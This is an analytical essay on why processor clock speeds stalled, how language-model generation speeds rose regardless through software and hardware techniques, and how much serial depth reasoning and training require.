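The figures don't support this as a claim about serial speed. They covered only two months, with about 48,000 desktop results against 186,000 in all of 2024. They also described the computers that people chose to test, so the average can fall even when every chip is getting faster. Suppose half the users have a chip that scores 40 and half have one that scores 20, for an average of 30. A year later both chips are 5% faster, but 60% of users have the slower one. The average is now 29.4. PassMark suggested that users might be buying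 cheaper or less power-hungry machines, or that background software might be slowing them down.

The headline scores measure total performance as well. TechSpot attributes a 58.6% rise in desktop performance to one AMD workstation chip from 2023, which has 96 cores.

### Total performance

SPEC publishes a "speed" score, which measures how long a machine takes to finish one task, and a "rate" score, which measures how many tasks it finishes in a given time. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, compared the two for machines sold between 1998 and 2023. Growth in speed scores slowed around 2005, while growth in rate scores continued at about its earlier pace until slowing around 2015.

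Coyle and Hampton also matched the SPEC scores to chip prices. From 2000 to 2022, the cost of computation fell almost a thousandfold measured by rate, but only a little more than tenfold measured by speed. After 2015, the cost of integer computation fell by about 11% a year measured by rate and about 5% a year measured by speed, though the uncertainty in the speed figure was large enough that the cost may not have fallen at all. They caution that SPEC's results come mainly from high-end servers, so home computers may have followed a different path.

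People who wanted the most computing for their money therefore noticed the end of the old trend about a decade later than people who wanted a single task to finish sooner. Solomonoff's model of a takeoff depends on the price of computing, so the first ten years of the stall hardly affected it.

### Why clocks stalled

A processor uses power each time its transistors switch, because each switch charges or discharges a small amount of capacitance. The power this takes is approximately

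dynamic power ≈ capacitance × voltage² × frequency

All of this power turns into heat, which has to leave through the chip's surface. For about thirty years, engineers could raise the frequency without making chips hotter by following a method that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. The method, called *Dennard scaling*, was to shrink every dimension of a transistor by about 30% per generation and reduce the voltage by the same proportion, which kept the electric fields inside the transistor constant (*Trends in Processor Architecture*, 2018).

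The first column of figures below shows what this does in one generation, and the other two show what happens if the voltage can no longer fall.

| Multiplied by, per generation | Dennard scaling | Voltage fixed, clock still rising | Voltage fixed, clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 | 0.7 |
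| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Power per square millimetre | 1 | 2.04 | 1.43 |

Under Dennard scaling, each generation of chips fit twice as many transistors in the same area, ran 43% faster and gave off the same heat. If the voltage stays fixed, raising the clock speed at that pace doubles the heat per square millimetre every generation, or about every two years. Even at a fixed clock speed, heat per square millimetre rises by 43% each generation, so designers have to leave parts of the chip switched off or run them slowly.

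The supply voltage stopped falling because of *leakage*, the current that flows through a transistor when it is off. A transistor turns on when its input passes a *threshold voltage*. If engineers lower the supply voltage, they also have to lower the threshold, or the transistor switches too slowly. But a lower threshold increases leakage. In a conventional transistor at room temperature, the threshold must rise by at least 60 millivolts to cut leakage tenfold. Lowering the threshold by 0.2 volts therefore multiplies leakage by about 2,150 if the figure is 60 millivolts, and by 100 if it is 100 millivolts. Dennard's recipe ignored leakage, which was negligible in the large transistors of 1974. By the mid-2000s, leakage accounted for a large part of a chip's power use.

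Sources date the end of Dennard scaling to different years between 2004 and 2007. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) places it around 2006, says it limited clock speeds in practice to about 4 GHz, and links it to Intel's decision in 2004 to cancel two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk. Graphics chips started with much slower clocks, so their clock speeds could keep rising for longer. They were still rising with each generation in 2019, according to *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019).

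The power equation also shows why chipmakers chose more cores. Over much of a chip's range, voltage must rise roughly in proportion to frequency, so power grows with about the cube of the frequency. Running a core 20% faster takes about 1.2³ = 1.73 times the power. Running it 20% slower takes about 0.8³ = 0.51 times the power, so two slower cores use about as much power as one core at the original speed and together do 1.6 times as much work. A serial task takes 25% longer on a slower core. Most buyers gained from this tradeoff, and Preshing concludes that economics as well as technology shaped the trend. The National Research Council also gave the cost of power as the main reason for the stall.

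### Delays in wires and memory

Faster transistors alone would not have kept single-thread performance growing, because signals also have to travel between them. Shrinking a wire raises its resistance, so a signal doesn't cross it any sooner. Designers reduce the delay in long wires by inserting *repeaters*, small amplifiers that refresh the signal along the way. Repeaters use power and space without computing anything, and *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) estimated that they made up 50–80% of the gates in high-performance chips.

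Main memory is slower still, and a processor typically waits around 80 nanoseconds for data from it, which is 8 cycles at 100 MHz but 400 cycles at 5 GHz. Designers reduce these waits by having the processor keep recently used data in *caches*, small fast memories on the chip, and predict which data and instructions the program will need next. When a prediction is wrong, the processor has to discard the work that relied on it.

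A faster clock shortens the time a program spends working but not the time it spends waiting for memory. *45-year CPU evolution* (2018) divides the cycles a processor needs for each instruction into working cycles and cycles spent waiting for memory. If a program spends 60% of its time working and 40% waiting, doubling the clock cuts its running time to 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 of the original, a speed-up of 1.43. Amdahl's law also applies here, with memory as the part that doesn't improve, so the rule that faster processors help with everything holds only if memory gets faster too.

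### Is it a limit of deep physics?

The LessWrong list calls on sceptics to show that a deep physical limit caused the stall. The evidence does not show this. Clock speeds stalled because faster silicon transistors would produce too much heat at the prices customers will pay for power and cooling. One part of the problem does have a fundamental cause, since the 60-millivolt figure follows from the thermal energy of electrons at room temperature. But that figure applies only to conventional transistors, and it falls as the chip gets colder.

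The speed of light is a more general limit. Light travels 6 cm in one cycle at 5 GHz, and signals in a chip's wires are much slower. A large chip is 2 or 3 cm across, so light could cross it and come back in about one cycle. At 50 GHz, light would travel only 6 mm per cycle. This restricts how far apart two parts can be if they exchange signals every cycle, but it doesn't set a maximum clock speed, because designers can make the parts smaller or allow several cycles for signals between distant ones. Memory access is far slower than this limit requires. Light needs about 0.7 nanoseconds to reach a memory chip 10 cm away and return, less than a hundredth of the usual wait.

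Heat is the more immediate obstacle. The graphics chips in *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* mostly use between 1.2 and 1.8 watts per square millimetre, about twenty times as much per unit area as a kitchen hotplate. Temperature already limits the last few per cent of clock speed. Engadget's *Intel’s latest desktop CPU hits 6.2GHz without overclocking, breaking another speed record* says that Intel's 6.2 GHz chip adds 100 MHz only while it is below a set temperature. Cnews.cz's *S novou generací procesorů Intel to vypadá bledě* describes a next generation that reportedly won't exceed 5.1 GHz when the silicon is hotter than 90 °C. Hobbyists have run Intel desktop chips at just over 9 GHz by cooling them with liquid helium, so the transistors can switch faster than they do in chips as sold. But 9 GHz is less than one doubling above 6.2 GHz, and no data centre could be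 run that way.

rwallace's figures for the brain relied on Landauer's limit, which concerns energy instead of speed. The physicist Rolf Landauer derived this minimum energy for erasing one bit in 1961. It is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The formula doesn't contain a time, so it can't say how soon one step may follow another. It limits speed only indirectly, through the power supply, and for a single chain of steps that hardly matters. A processor that carried out 5 billion steps a second and erased 1,000 bits in each would need at least 15 billionths of a watt. Even a thousand times as many steps per second would take only 15 millionths of a watt. A computer that avoids erasing information could in principle use less than the limit.

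Physics limits speed itself, but the limit is far above present clock speeds. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with average energy E above its lowest state needs at least h/4E, where h is Planck's constant, to change into a fully distinguishable state. For one electronvolt, roughly the energy an electron gains in a circuit running at one volt, this is about one femtosecond, or 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. A cycle at 5 GHz lasts 200,000 times as long. Clock speeds are unlikely to rise by that factor, because a useful cycle has to fit in many switches in a row, but the theorem still allows clocks much faster than today's.

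### Faster kinds of logic

Some laboratory circuits already run much faster than desktop processors. In *superconducting logic*, circuits without electrical resistance pass along pulses that last about a picosecond, a thousandth of a nanosecond. In 1999, Chen and colleagues at Stony Brook University reported that a superconducting circuit that halves the frequency of a stream of pulses worked at up to 770 GHz. Whole superconducting processors are much slower. Ishida and colleagues in Japan demonstrated one running at 32 GHz in 2020, about five times the clock speed of the fastest desktop chip, but it handled only 4 bits at a time, while a desktop processor handles 64.

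That clock speed also overstates how quickly the processor finishes a chain of steps. Each gate in the design takes a full cycle, so an instruction needs many cycles, and an instruction that depends on the previous result has to wait until all those cycles are done. Engineers could overlap independent instructions, but this raises throughput rather than serial speed. The Pentium 4 made a milder version of the same tradeoff, running at a high clock speed but doing fairly little work per cycle.

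Superconducting circuits also have to be kept around 4 degrees above absolute zero, and a refrigerator uses several hundred watts to remove each watt of heat at that temperature. This could be practical for large computers if the circuits used little enough power, but not for phones and laptops. The components are also much bigger than transistors, and nobody has made a superconducting memory as compact as ordinary chips. If the data had to come from memory outside the refrigerator, the processor would be idle most of the time.

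*Optical logic* uses light to switch light. In 2022, Guo and colleagues at Caltech reported a switch that worked in about 46 femtoseconds, compared with several picoseconds for an electronic gate. Beams of light normally pass through each other without effect, so they need a special material and a fairly long path to interact. These devices are often millimetres long, and light takes about 7 picoseconds to cross a millimetre of the material. A pulse can therefore take longer to get through the device than a transistor takes to switch, even though the optical switching is about a hundred times faster. Optical switches also use much more energy than transistors. Light is hard to store, so designs usually convert signals back to electronic form to store them, which takes more time.

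Neither technology has produced a general-purpose processor that runs ordinary programs faster than a silicon one. Their measured speeds are good evidence against a deep physical limit near 6 GHz, but much weaker evidence about when serial speed might start rising quickly again. A rapid rise would require a fast switch, a compact fast memory, and a way to manufacture billions of the new components.

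## How AI models got faster on chips whose clocks had stalled

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the computer passes a list of numbers through the model's *layers* in order, and it normally can't start on the next token until it has finished the current one. A running model's serial speed is therefore the number of tokens it produces per second in a single stream of text. This speed has risen several-fold since early 2024, although clock speeds have hardly changed.

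### From clock cycles to tokens

In Yudkowsky's comparison, processors took about ten million times as many steps per second as neurons. Ege Erdil, a researcher at the AI research organisation Epoch, argued in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (29 January 2024) that such comparisons are a poor guide to how fast an AI thinks. Erdil started from Nvidia's A100, a graphics chip (GPU) with a clock speed of 1.41 GHz. Reading from the chip's nearest cache takes about 30 cycles, and reading from the next one takes 200 to 350. Because of these and other delays, even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation inside a layer, takes about 4.5 microseconds (µs), or more than 6,000 cycles.

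Erdil assumed a model with 100 layers and at least two matrix multiplications in a row in each:

200 × 4.5 µs = 0.9 milliseconds (ms) per token, or about 1,100 tokens a second

At that speed, the multiplications would be so small that most of the chip would sit idle. A multiplication that uses the chip well takes about 100 µs:

200 × 100 µs = 20 ms per token, or 50 tokens a second

In the 20 ms the chip takes to produce one token, its clock ticks 28 million times and a neuron fires about twice. A token involves far more work than one firing, but almost all of the chip's ten-million-fold lead in speed is gone by the time it has produced one.

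The same calculation gives almost the same initial result for a newer chip, the H100. *ForgeMegakernel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates from timings on that chip that each separately started operation of this kind adds 4.63 µs to the time needed to read its data. With 200 operations per token, that allows about 1,080 tokens a second. The H100's clock ran at 1.98 GHz, 40% faster than the A100's, but starting an operation took no less time.

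Programmers can avoid most of this delay by starting fewer operations. Ordinary software starts between 280 and 448 operations per token on an H100. Li and colleagues had AI coding agents write *megakernels*, programs that do all the work for a token after a single start. That start takes 9.3 µs, so if it were the only delay, the limit would now be over 100,000 tokens a second.

The measured gains were much smaller because the chip still has to read the model from memory. A model with eight billion *parameters*, the numbers it learned in training, takes up about 16 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes each. An H100 can read 3,350 GB a second, so reading the model once takes 4.8 ms. Li and colleagues measured 5.6 ms per token (179 tokens a second) with the megakernel and 6.0 ms (166 tokens a second) with ordinary software. Across all the models they compared, the megakernels were 1.21 times as fast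 on average when tested on their own. This is a small example of AI systems speeding up other AI systems without a new chip.

### The memory ceiling

Since every token requires reading the whole of an ordinary model, a single stream of text has a simple upper limit, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives as

tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth / size of the model

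A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, so one H100 could produce at most 24 tokens a second, even if it had room for the model. A phone that reads 77 GB a second can run an eight-billion-parameter model, compressed to half a byte per parameter, at about 19 tokens a second.

The chip's arithmetic units are mostly idle during this reading. For a seven-billion-parameter model on an A100, *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) puts the memory limit at about 145 tokens a second and the arithmetic limit at roughly 10,000. Companies use the idle units by *batching*, which means reading the parameters once and using them for many requests. By the formula in *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), an H100 can serve about 300 short requests together before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Batching that many requests raises total throughput about 300-fold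 without speeding up any single response.

### Splitting the model over several chips

If several chips each hold part of every layer, they can read their parts at the same time. However, they have to combine their results several times per layer before any of them can continue. Erdil's simpler model of the time per token is

time = 2·L·r·t·(√N − 1) + W / (N·B)

L is the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer, t the delay for one hop between chips, N the number of chips, W the size of the model, and B the memory bandwidth of each chip. Adding chips shortens the reading time but lengthens the exchanges. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, four exchanges per layer and a delay of 1 µs give these results on H100s:

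| Chips | Reading | Exchanges | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (if the model fitted) | 42.4 ms | None | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

Beyond 26 chips, buying more makes the model slower. For large models, the shortest possible time per token is roughly proportional to

(L·r·t)^(2/3) × (W/B)^(1/3)

Halving the delay between chips therefore cuts the time by about 37%, while doubling the memory bandwidth cuts it by about 21%. Erdil concluded that communication delay limits fast text generation more than memory bandwidth does, at least for short texts. With long texts, the chips also have to reread stored data about everything the model has read and written so far. For Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, they have to read 36 GB of this data for each new token after 100,000 tokens, so generation slows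 down as a train of thought gets longer.

Erdil's more detailed model adds 4 µs to start each multiplication and at least 6.8 µs for each exchange. Over 80 layers, these fixed delays add up to about 3.5 ms per token, more than half of the total time per token at the H100's top speed. In this model, Llama 3 70B, at one byte per parameter, reaches at most 105 tokens a second on Nvidia's V100 of 2017, 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100 of 2022. Newer chips alone would therefore have sped up AI by only 45% in five years, or about 8% a year, which is about as slowly as they now speed up ordinary single-threaded programs.

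*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia, calculates that 128 chips with current memory could run the 405-billion-parameter Llama at 776 tokens a second, whereas Erdil's maximum for that model on H100s is 122. The Nvidia estimate is much higher because it assumes shorter delays of 1.5 µs per exchange, based on what other fast hardware had achieved. Even at that speed, three exchanges in each of 126 layers would take 0.57 ms per token, which would limit the model to about 1,760 tokens a second with infinitely fast memory.

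In that study, the same 128 chips could also produce a total of 337,000 tokens a second if each stream ran at only 28 tokens a second, which means about 12,000 streams. A company with a fixed stock of chips must therefore choose between a few fast AI workers and many slow ones.

### Faster memory and smaller numbers

GPUs keep a model in separate memory chips beside the processor. Some companies instead keep the whole model in *SRAM*, the fast memory that processors use for caches. Groq's chips read up to 80,000 GB a second, about 24 times as much as an H100. Erdil's formula predicts that this would make text generation about 2.9 times as fast, the cube root of 24. He found that Groq's service was generally two to three times as fast as the quickest Nvidia-based one.

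The main drawback is limited memory. A Groq chip holds about 0.23 GB, so a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each needs more than 300 chips. Cerebras, another chipmaker, reduces the delays between chips by making a single chip from a whole silicon wafer. According to *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on gwern.net, Cerebras hardware ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 1,500 tokens a second.

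Engineers can also store each parameter less precisely, so there is less data to read. Halving the number of bits should make the fastest setup about 26% faster. In Erdil's detailed model, which also accounts for cost, Llama 3 70B generates 83 tokens a second with 16-bit parameters, 99 with 8-bit ones and 122 with 4-bit ones. Coarser rounding eventually makes the answers worse, and it doesn't shorten the fixed delay of each exchange.

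### Smaller, shallower and sparser models

A smaller model is faster, though usually less capable. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed falls with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model a quarter of the size runs about twice as fast. Measurements of Google's PaLM models fit the rule well. The shortest times per token were 4 ms with 8 billion parameters, 13 ms with 62 billion and 32 ms with 540 billion.

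The number of layers matters more than their width because every layer adds exchanges. PaLM runs the two main parts of each layer at the same time, which can halve the number of exchanges. In the Llama example, halving them would raise the maximum from 235 tokens a second to about 360.

In a sparse model, or *mixture of experts*, each token uses only a few of many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, so the chips read less data. Erdil's maximum for DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model with 671 billion parameters, is 215 tokens a second, well above the 122 for the smaller but dense Llama. This advantage shrinks when many requests share the chips, because different requests use different experts. If each token uses a random 1/32 of the experts, a batch of 100 requests uses about 96% of them.

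### Producing several tokens per pass

*Speculative decoding* makes text generation partly parallel. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. This works because a model can process several tokens at once if it already has them, as it does when it processes a prompt.

Suppose the small model gave its guessed token probability q and the large model gives it probability p. The system accepts the guess with probability p/q, or always if p is at least q. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives more probability than the small model did. The final text has exactly the same probability distribution as if the large model had written it alone, so its quality does not drop.

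If the system accepts each guess with probability a and the small model makes g guesses at a time, one pass of the large model yields on average

(1 − a^g) / (1 − a) tokens

With a = 0.8 and g = 5, this is 3.4 tokens. If each guess takes a tenth as long as a pass of the large model, a round takes 1.5 times as long as one pass, and the model writes about 2.2 times as fast. More guesses don't help much, because the average yield can't exceed five tokens per pass at that acceptance rate. Erdil found acceptance rates between 0.7 and 0.9 and estimated that speculative decoding could roughly halve the time per token. The method needs extra arithmetic and room for a second model, and it helps less on text that is hard to predict.

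A *text diffusion* model goes further by starting with a block of blank or random tokens and revising the whole block over several rounds. If it finishes 100 tokens in 20 rounds, it needs a fifth as many passes as a model that writes one token per pass. Each round still goes through all the layers in order, with the same exchanges between chips, and fewer rounds tend to make the text worse.

### Measured speeds

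Commercial services often run more slowly than their hardware allows because people read their output. *Human-Less LLM Serving* puts the usual target for interactive services at 50 to 100 ms per token, or 10 to 20 tokens a second. The fastest reported speeds are a better guide to how fast AI systems could run when working for other AI systems.

In spring 2024, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis listed a top speed of about 150 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B on Nvidia hardware, according to Erdil. In June 2026, Xiaomi claimed that it had run a trillion-parameter model at over 1,000 tokens a second on a standard eight-GPU server (Gizchina, *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!*, 2026). EconoTimes reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 848 tokens a second in a single-session test on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of linked GPUs (*Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens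 per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, 2026). Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* reports Amazon's claims for its coding model Ergo.

| Date | Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Llama 3 70B | Nvidia GPUs | About 150 | Independent listing |
| June 2026 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Eight GPUs | Over 1,000 | Company claim |
| November 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GB300 NVL72 | 848 | Reported test |
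| December 2026 | Ergo | Amazon's Trainium3 | Over 400 | Company claim |
| December 2026 | Ergo | Trainium3 with an SRAM chip | Up to 2,200 | Company claim |

These examples were selected because they are fast. Amazon said that models about as capable as Ergo usually run at less than half of Ergo's ordinary speed, which would put them at about 200 tokens a second or less. The DeepSeek result is useful because the same rack had reached only 596 tokens a second about a month earlier. The 42% gain presumably came from better software or different settings.

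### Compared with people

Erdil wrote that 50 tokens a second was "not too far from human reading speed". In the comments under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, however, 50 tokens a second counts as about 20 words a second, while a fast typist manages perhaps one. People typically speak two or three words a second and read about four, so by that count even 50 tokens a second is about five times normal reading speed.

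| Activity | Words per second |
|---|---|
| Typing quickly | 1 |
| Speaking | 2.5 |
| Reading | 4 |
| Model at 50 tokens a second | 20 |
| Model at 848 tokens a second | 340 |
| Model at 2,200 tokens a second | 880 |

These ratios overstate how much faster models solve problems than people do. People type more slowly than they think, and they don't need to put every thought into words. A model may need many more words than a person to solve the same problem. At 848 tokens a second, a model takes about a minute to write 50,000 tokens of reasoning. If a person solves the problem in ten minutes, the model is about ten times as fast, even though it writes hundreds of times as fast as the person types. The gap shrinks further if the model has to wait for a program to run.

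Tokens per second also doesn't measure quality. A computer can print random words very quickly, and a calculator does arithmetic much faster than any language model. Erdil therefore preferred to compare total computation. He put the brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the same as an H100, and estimated that this much computation could run the language models of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. In his view, those models didn't think faster than people in any meaningful sense. But total computation measures throughput, so it can't show how long a chain of thought takes.

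Other commenters preferred to time AI models and people on tasks that both can do. One estimated that the language models of 2024 did such tasks at 10 to 100 times human speed. This seems the better test for a takeoff, although it leaves out the tasks that only people can do, which made up most of research in 2024. An AI that has only just learned to do a task may also be slow at it. Erdil gave the example of chess in 1997. He thought programs running on home computers of that time could have matched the best players only with vastly more time per move. Another commenter doubted that extra time would have been enough, because the programs searched so inefficiently.

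### The rate of increase and the room left

The serial speed of AI models has risen while clock speeds stalled. The top reported speed on Nvidia hardware rose 5.7-fold in about two and a half years, from 150 tokens a second for Llama in April 2024 to 848 for DeepSeek in November 2026. It roughly doubled each year, but this is only an estimate because the two models are different and were tested under different conditions. The single-thread performance of ordinary processors, growing at 10% a year, would have risen by less than 30% in that time. Using the 2,200 tokens a second on Amazon's SRAM chip as the endpoint would give a higher rate, but part of the increase would come from switching to another kind of hardware that was already available in 2024.

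Davies and colleagues expected near-future hardware to reach 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second with long texts. They thought reaching 10,000 would take smaller models, shorter texts or new methods. Their calculation assumes one token per pass, so speculative decoding could perhaps double their figures. Speeds could then reach between two and seven times DeepSeek's 848 tokens a second without a major new method.

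*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* is more optimistic. It suggests shrinking models repeatedly, designing programming languages that need fewer tokens, wiring a model's parameters permanently into a chip, and running that chip at a much higher clock speed with extreme cooling. The essay's guess is that these changes could eventually cut a programming task from 1,500 ms to about 10 ms, a 150-fold speedup. Nobody has combined them all, and some of the gains would overlap.

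An engineer in the comments under Erdil's post proposed giving every connection in a model its own circuit. He estimated that the machine could run about a million times as fast as a brain, but it would need roughly 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100 for a model with 175 billion parameters. Someone replied that 10¹⁵ such circuits on one flat chip would span more than a kilometre, so the speed of light would limit a shared clock to about 300,000 cycles a second. The engineer answered that separate regions could keep their own fast clocks, but each token would still have to wait for signals to travel between them.

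Engineers can also use most of the available improvements only a limited number of times, unlike the regular doublings in the 1996 series. They can halve the precision of 16-bit parameters only four times before reaching a single bit, and speculative decoding gives no further speedup once the large model accepts every guess.

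## Steps in reasoning, training and experiments that must come one after another

Most ways to speed up a model work only a few times, so the number of steps an AI system has to take in a row matters. The *serial depth* of a task is the length of its longest chain of steps that must happen one after another.

### Problems that resist parallel work

Adding up a million numbers takes only 20 rounds with enough processors. In the first round, half a million processors each add two of the numbers. In the second, a quarter of a million each add two of the results, and so on. Complexity theorists call a problem efficiently parallel if the number of rounds grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the problem's size, and the number of processors no faster than a fixed power of the size itself.

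An ordinary computer can solve *P-complete* problems in a reasonable time, but they probably have no efficient parallel method. Anyone who found such a method for one of them could turn it into a method for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. Most theorists believe that some of those problems have no efficient parallel method, although nobody has proved it.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Rule 110, a pattern of black and white cells in which the colour of each cell depends only on the three nearest cells in the row above. To work out row 1,000, a computer has to go through the rows in order. Parallel processors can fill in all the cells of a row at once, so if each row has 1,000 cells, they reduce a million steps to 1,000. Adding more processors doesn't reduce the number of steps any further.

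A computer could skip some rows by looking up the answers in a table. The colour of a cell ten rows later depends on 21 cells, so the table needs 2²¹ entries, or about two million. Skipping 20 rows at a time takes about two trillion entries, and skipping 50 takes about 2.5 × 10³⁰. In many problems, as here, a modest cut in depth requires an exponential increase in hardware.

Liu and colleagues hypothesize that many important problems in machine learning need more serial computation, and that adding parallel computation alone won't solve them. Examples include simulating many interacting bodies, making sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory covers the hardest cases of a problem, so a parallel method may still work for most of the cases people care about, or give a good enough approximate answer. They also note that for some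 even harder problems, most of the computation is searching through a huge number of possibilities, which is easy to split among processors. The theory gives good reason to expect some unavoidable serial work in AI research, but it can't be used to estimate how much.

### Depth in a language model

A transformer with 100 layers passes its input through all 100 whether the input is ten words or ten thousand. Theorists have proved that one pass of such a model, with limited numerical precision, can solve only problems that a circuit of constant depth can solve. If P-complete problems are inherently serial, as is usually believed, a single pass can't solve them in general, and making the layers wider doesn't help unless they become exponentially wide.

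Step-by-step reasoning, or *chain of thought*, gets around this limit. The model writes down an intermediate result and uses it to produce the next one. Each token goes through all the layers, so generating 1,000 tokens with a 100-layer model can involve up to 100,000 layer computations, one after another. This extra depth takes more time, but it doesn't require a faster chip or a network with more layers.

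Diffusion models may not gain depth in the same way. Liu and colleagues prove that a diffusion model built on a constant-depth network stays within the constant-depth limit even with infinitely many rounds of revision. The result may not apply to systems that write text one block at a time, since each finished block can be an intermediate result for the next.

Liu and colleagues conclude that future progress depends partly on processors with faster clocks and shorter delays. This comes close to Claim A, but progress could require serial computation without requiring serial speed to keep rising. At 848 tokens a second, a model could write a chain of 100 million tokens in about 33 hours, if it didn't slow down as the text grew. Even very deep reasoning could therefore fit into a takeoff lasting months, if the model could make good use of such a long chain.

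### One long chain or many short ones

A model can generate a given number of tokens as one long chain of thought or as many short ones that run at the same time. A program can then take the most common answer from the short chains, which is called *majority voting*, or a checker can pick the best answer.

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, studied a puzzle in which many short chains of reasoning do badly. The model sees a list of links between points and must work out which of two end points is connected to a starting point. In the simplest version, the points form two separate paths, and the model can look up the neighbours of one point at a time. 49 lookups are enough to solve the puzzle when the paths have length 50. With 24 or fewer lookups, the model is right exactly half the time, and a vote among a million such answers is no more accurate.

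Voting can work if each chain does slightly better than chance, but it may take many chains. If each one is right 51% of the time, about 460 votes are needed to be right two-thirds of the time. At 50.1%, it takes about 46,000. Mirtaheri and colleagues describe a network with a series of junctions where the advantage over chance shrinks exponentially with the number of junctions, so the number of votes needed grows exponentially. Their proof assumes that a chain of thought explores the network one lookup at a time, which simplifies how a transformer works. They also tested small transformers trained on the puzzle and a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For both, over some range of chain lengths, slightly shorter chains needed many more attempts to reach the same accuracy.

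These puzzles were chosen because they are serial, so ordinary benchmarks are a fairer test. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared the two approaches on five open models and three reasoning benchmarks, with the same number of tokens for each. Chains that built on earlier attempts beat independent chains in 95.6% of configurations, improving accuracy by up to 46.7%. *L1* (2025), which trained models to control the length of their reasoning, also found that voting was almost always worse than a longer chain with the same number of tokens, although voting still improved some results by more than 10%.

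The gap between reasoning step by step and sampling many answers in parallel is especially large when a model has to carry out a long series of instructions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this with Google's Gemma 3 by taking a majority vote over many answers without reasoning, which together used as many tokens as one answer with reasoning. Voting improved accuracy only slightly, and it remained far below the accuracy of a chain of thought.

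Other experiments favour parallel attempts. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) compared ten independent answers with up to 40 rounds of the model revising its own answer. For the same number of tokens, the independent answers were much more likely to include a correct one. However, revising a finished answer is a different kind of serial work from reasoning for longer, and someone still has to recognise the correct answer. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) found that choosing among many short answers could beat a single answer with full reasoning and take much less time.

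The likelihood that a short attempt succeeds helps reconcile these results. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance, 22 attempts give a 90% chance that at least one is right. At 0.1% each, it takes about 2,300. In practice, once parallel sampling has solved the easy problems, each further problem often takes exponentially more computation, according to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026). Parallel attempts therefore work well in research where short attempts sometimes succeed and answers are easy to check, such as finding a short proof, but they are a poor substitute for long chains when each step depends on the last.

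### Weight updates and batch size

Training also consists of steps that must run in order. The computer takes a *batch* of text, measures the model's error (the *loss*), and calculates the *gradient*, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the loss. It then updates the parameters, and the next batch starts from the updated model. A run on 10 trillion tokens with 4 million tokens per batch takes 2.5 million updates in a row.

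Unlike transformers, recurrent networks must also process the positions within each text in order during training. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025), which reports on training such networks, concludes that little can be done on current hardware to speed up training on long sequences, apart from reducing overheads. If the most capable AI systems needed this kind of training, the serial speed of chips would matter much more than it does now.

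Larger batches can replace some of the updates, because one update based on twice as much text can do the work of two. This stops working when the gradient is already accurate enough that more text barely improves it. In a 2018 model by McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, the fall in loss from one update is

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_noise/b)

Here b is the batch size, ΔL_max is the improvement from an infinitely large batch, and b_noise is the *noise scale*, which measures how much the gradients of individual examples disagree. If the noise scale stays constant, reaching a given loss has these costs:

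| Batch size / noise scale | Updates / minimum | Data / minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 9 | 1.11 | 10 |

The *critical batch size* is the point beyond which larger batches save few updates for the extra data they use. In this model it equals the noise scale. A common estimate of the noise scale is

b_noise ≈ tr(Σ) / |G|²

The numerator is the variance of the gradients of individual examples, summed over all parameters, and the denominator is the squared length of the average gradient.

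This estimate depends on assumptions that don't hold for most language models, including a simpler method of updating the parameters, so Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They trained copies of a partly trained model for another 2 billion tokens, each with a different batch size, and looked for the largest batch that didn't make the loss noticeably worse. For models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens. The formula's estimates were too low by several orders of magnitude. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) also treats the formula as a useful intuition rather than an exact estimate.

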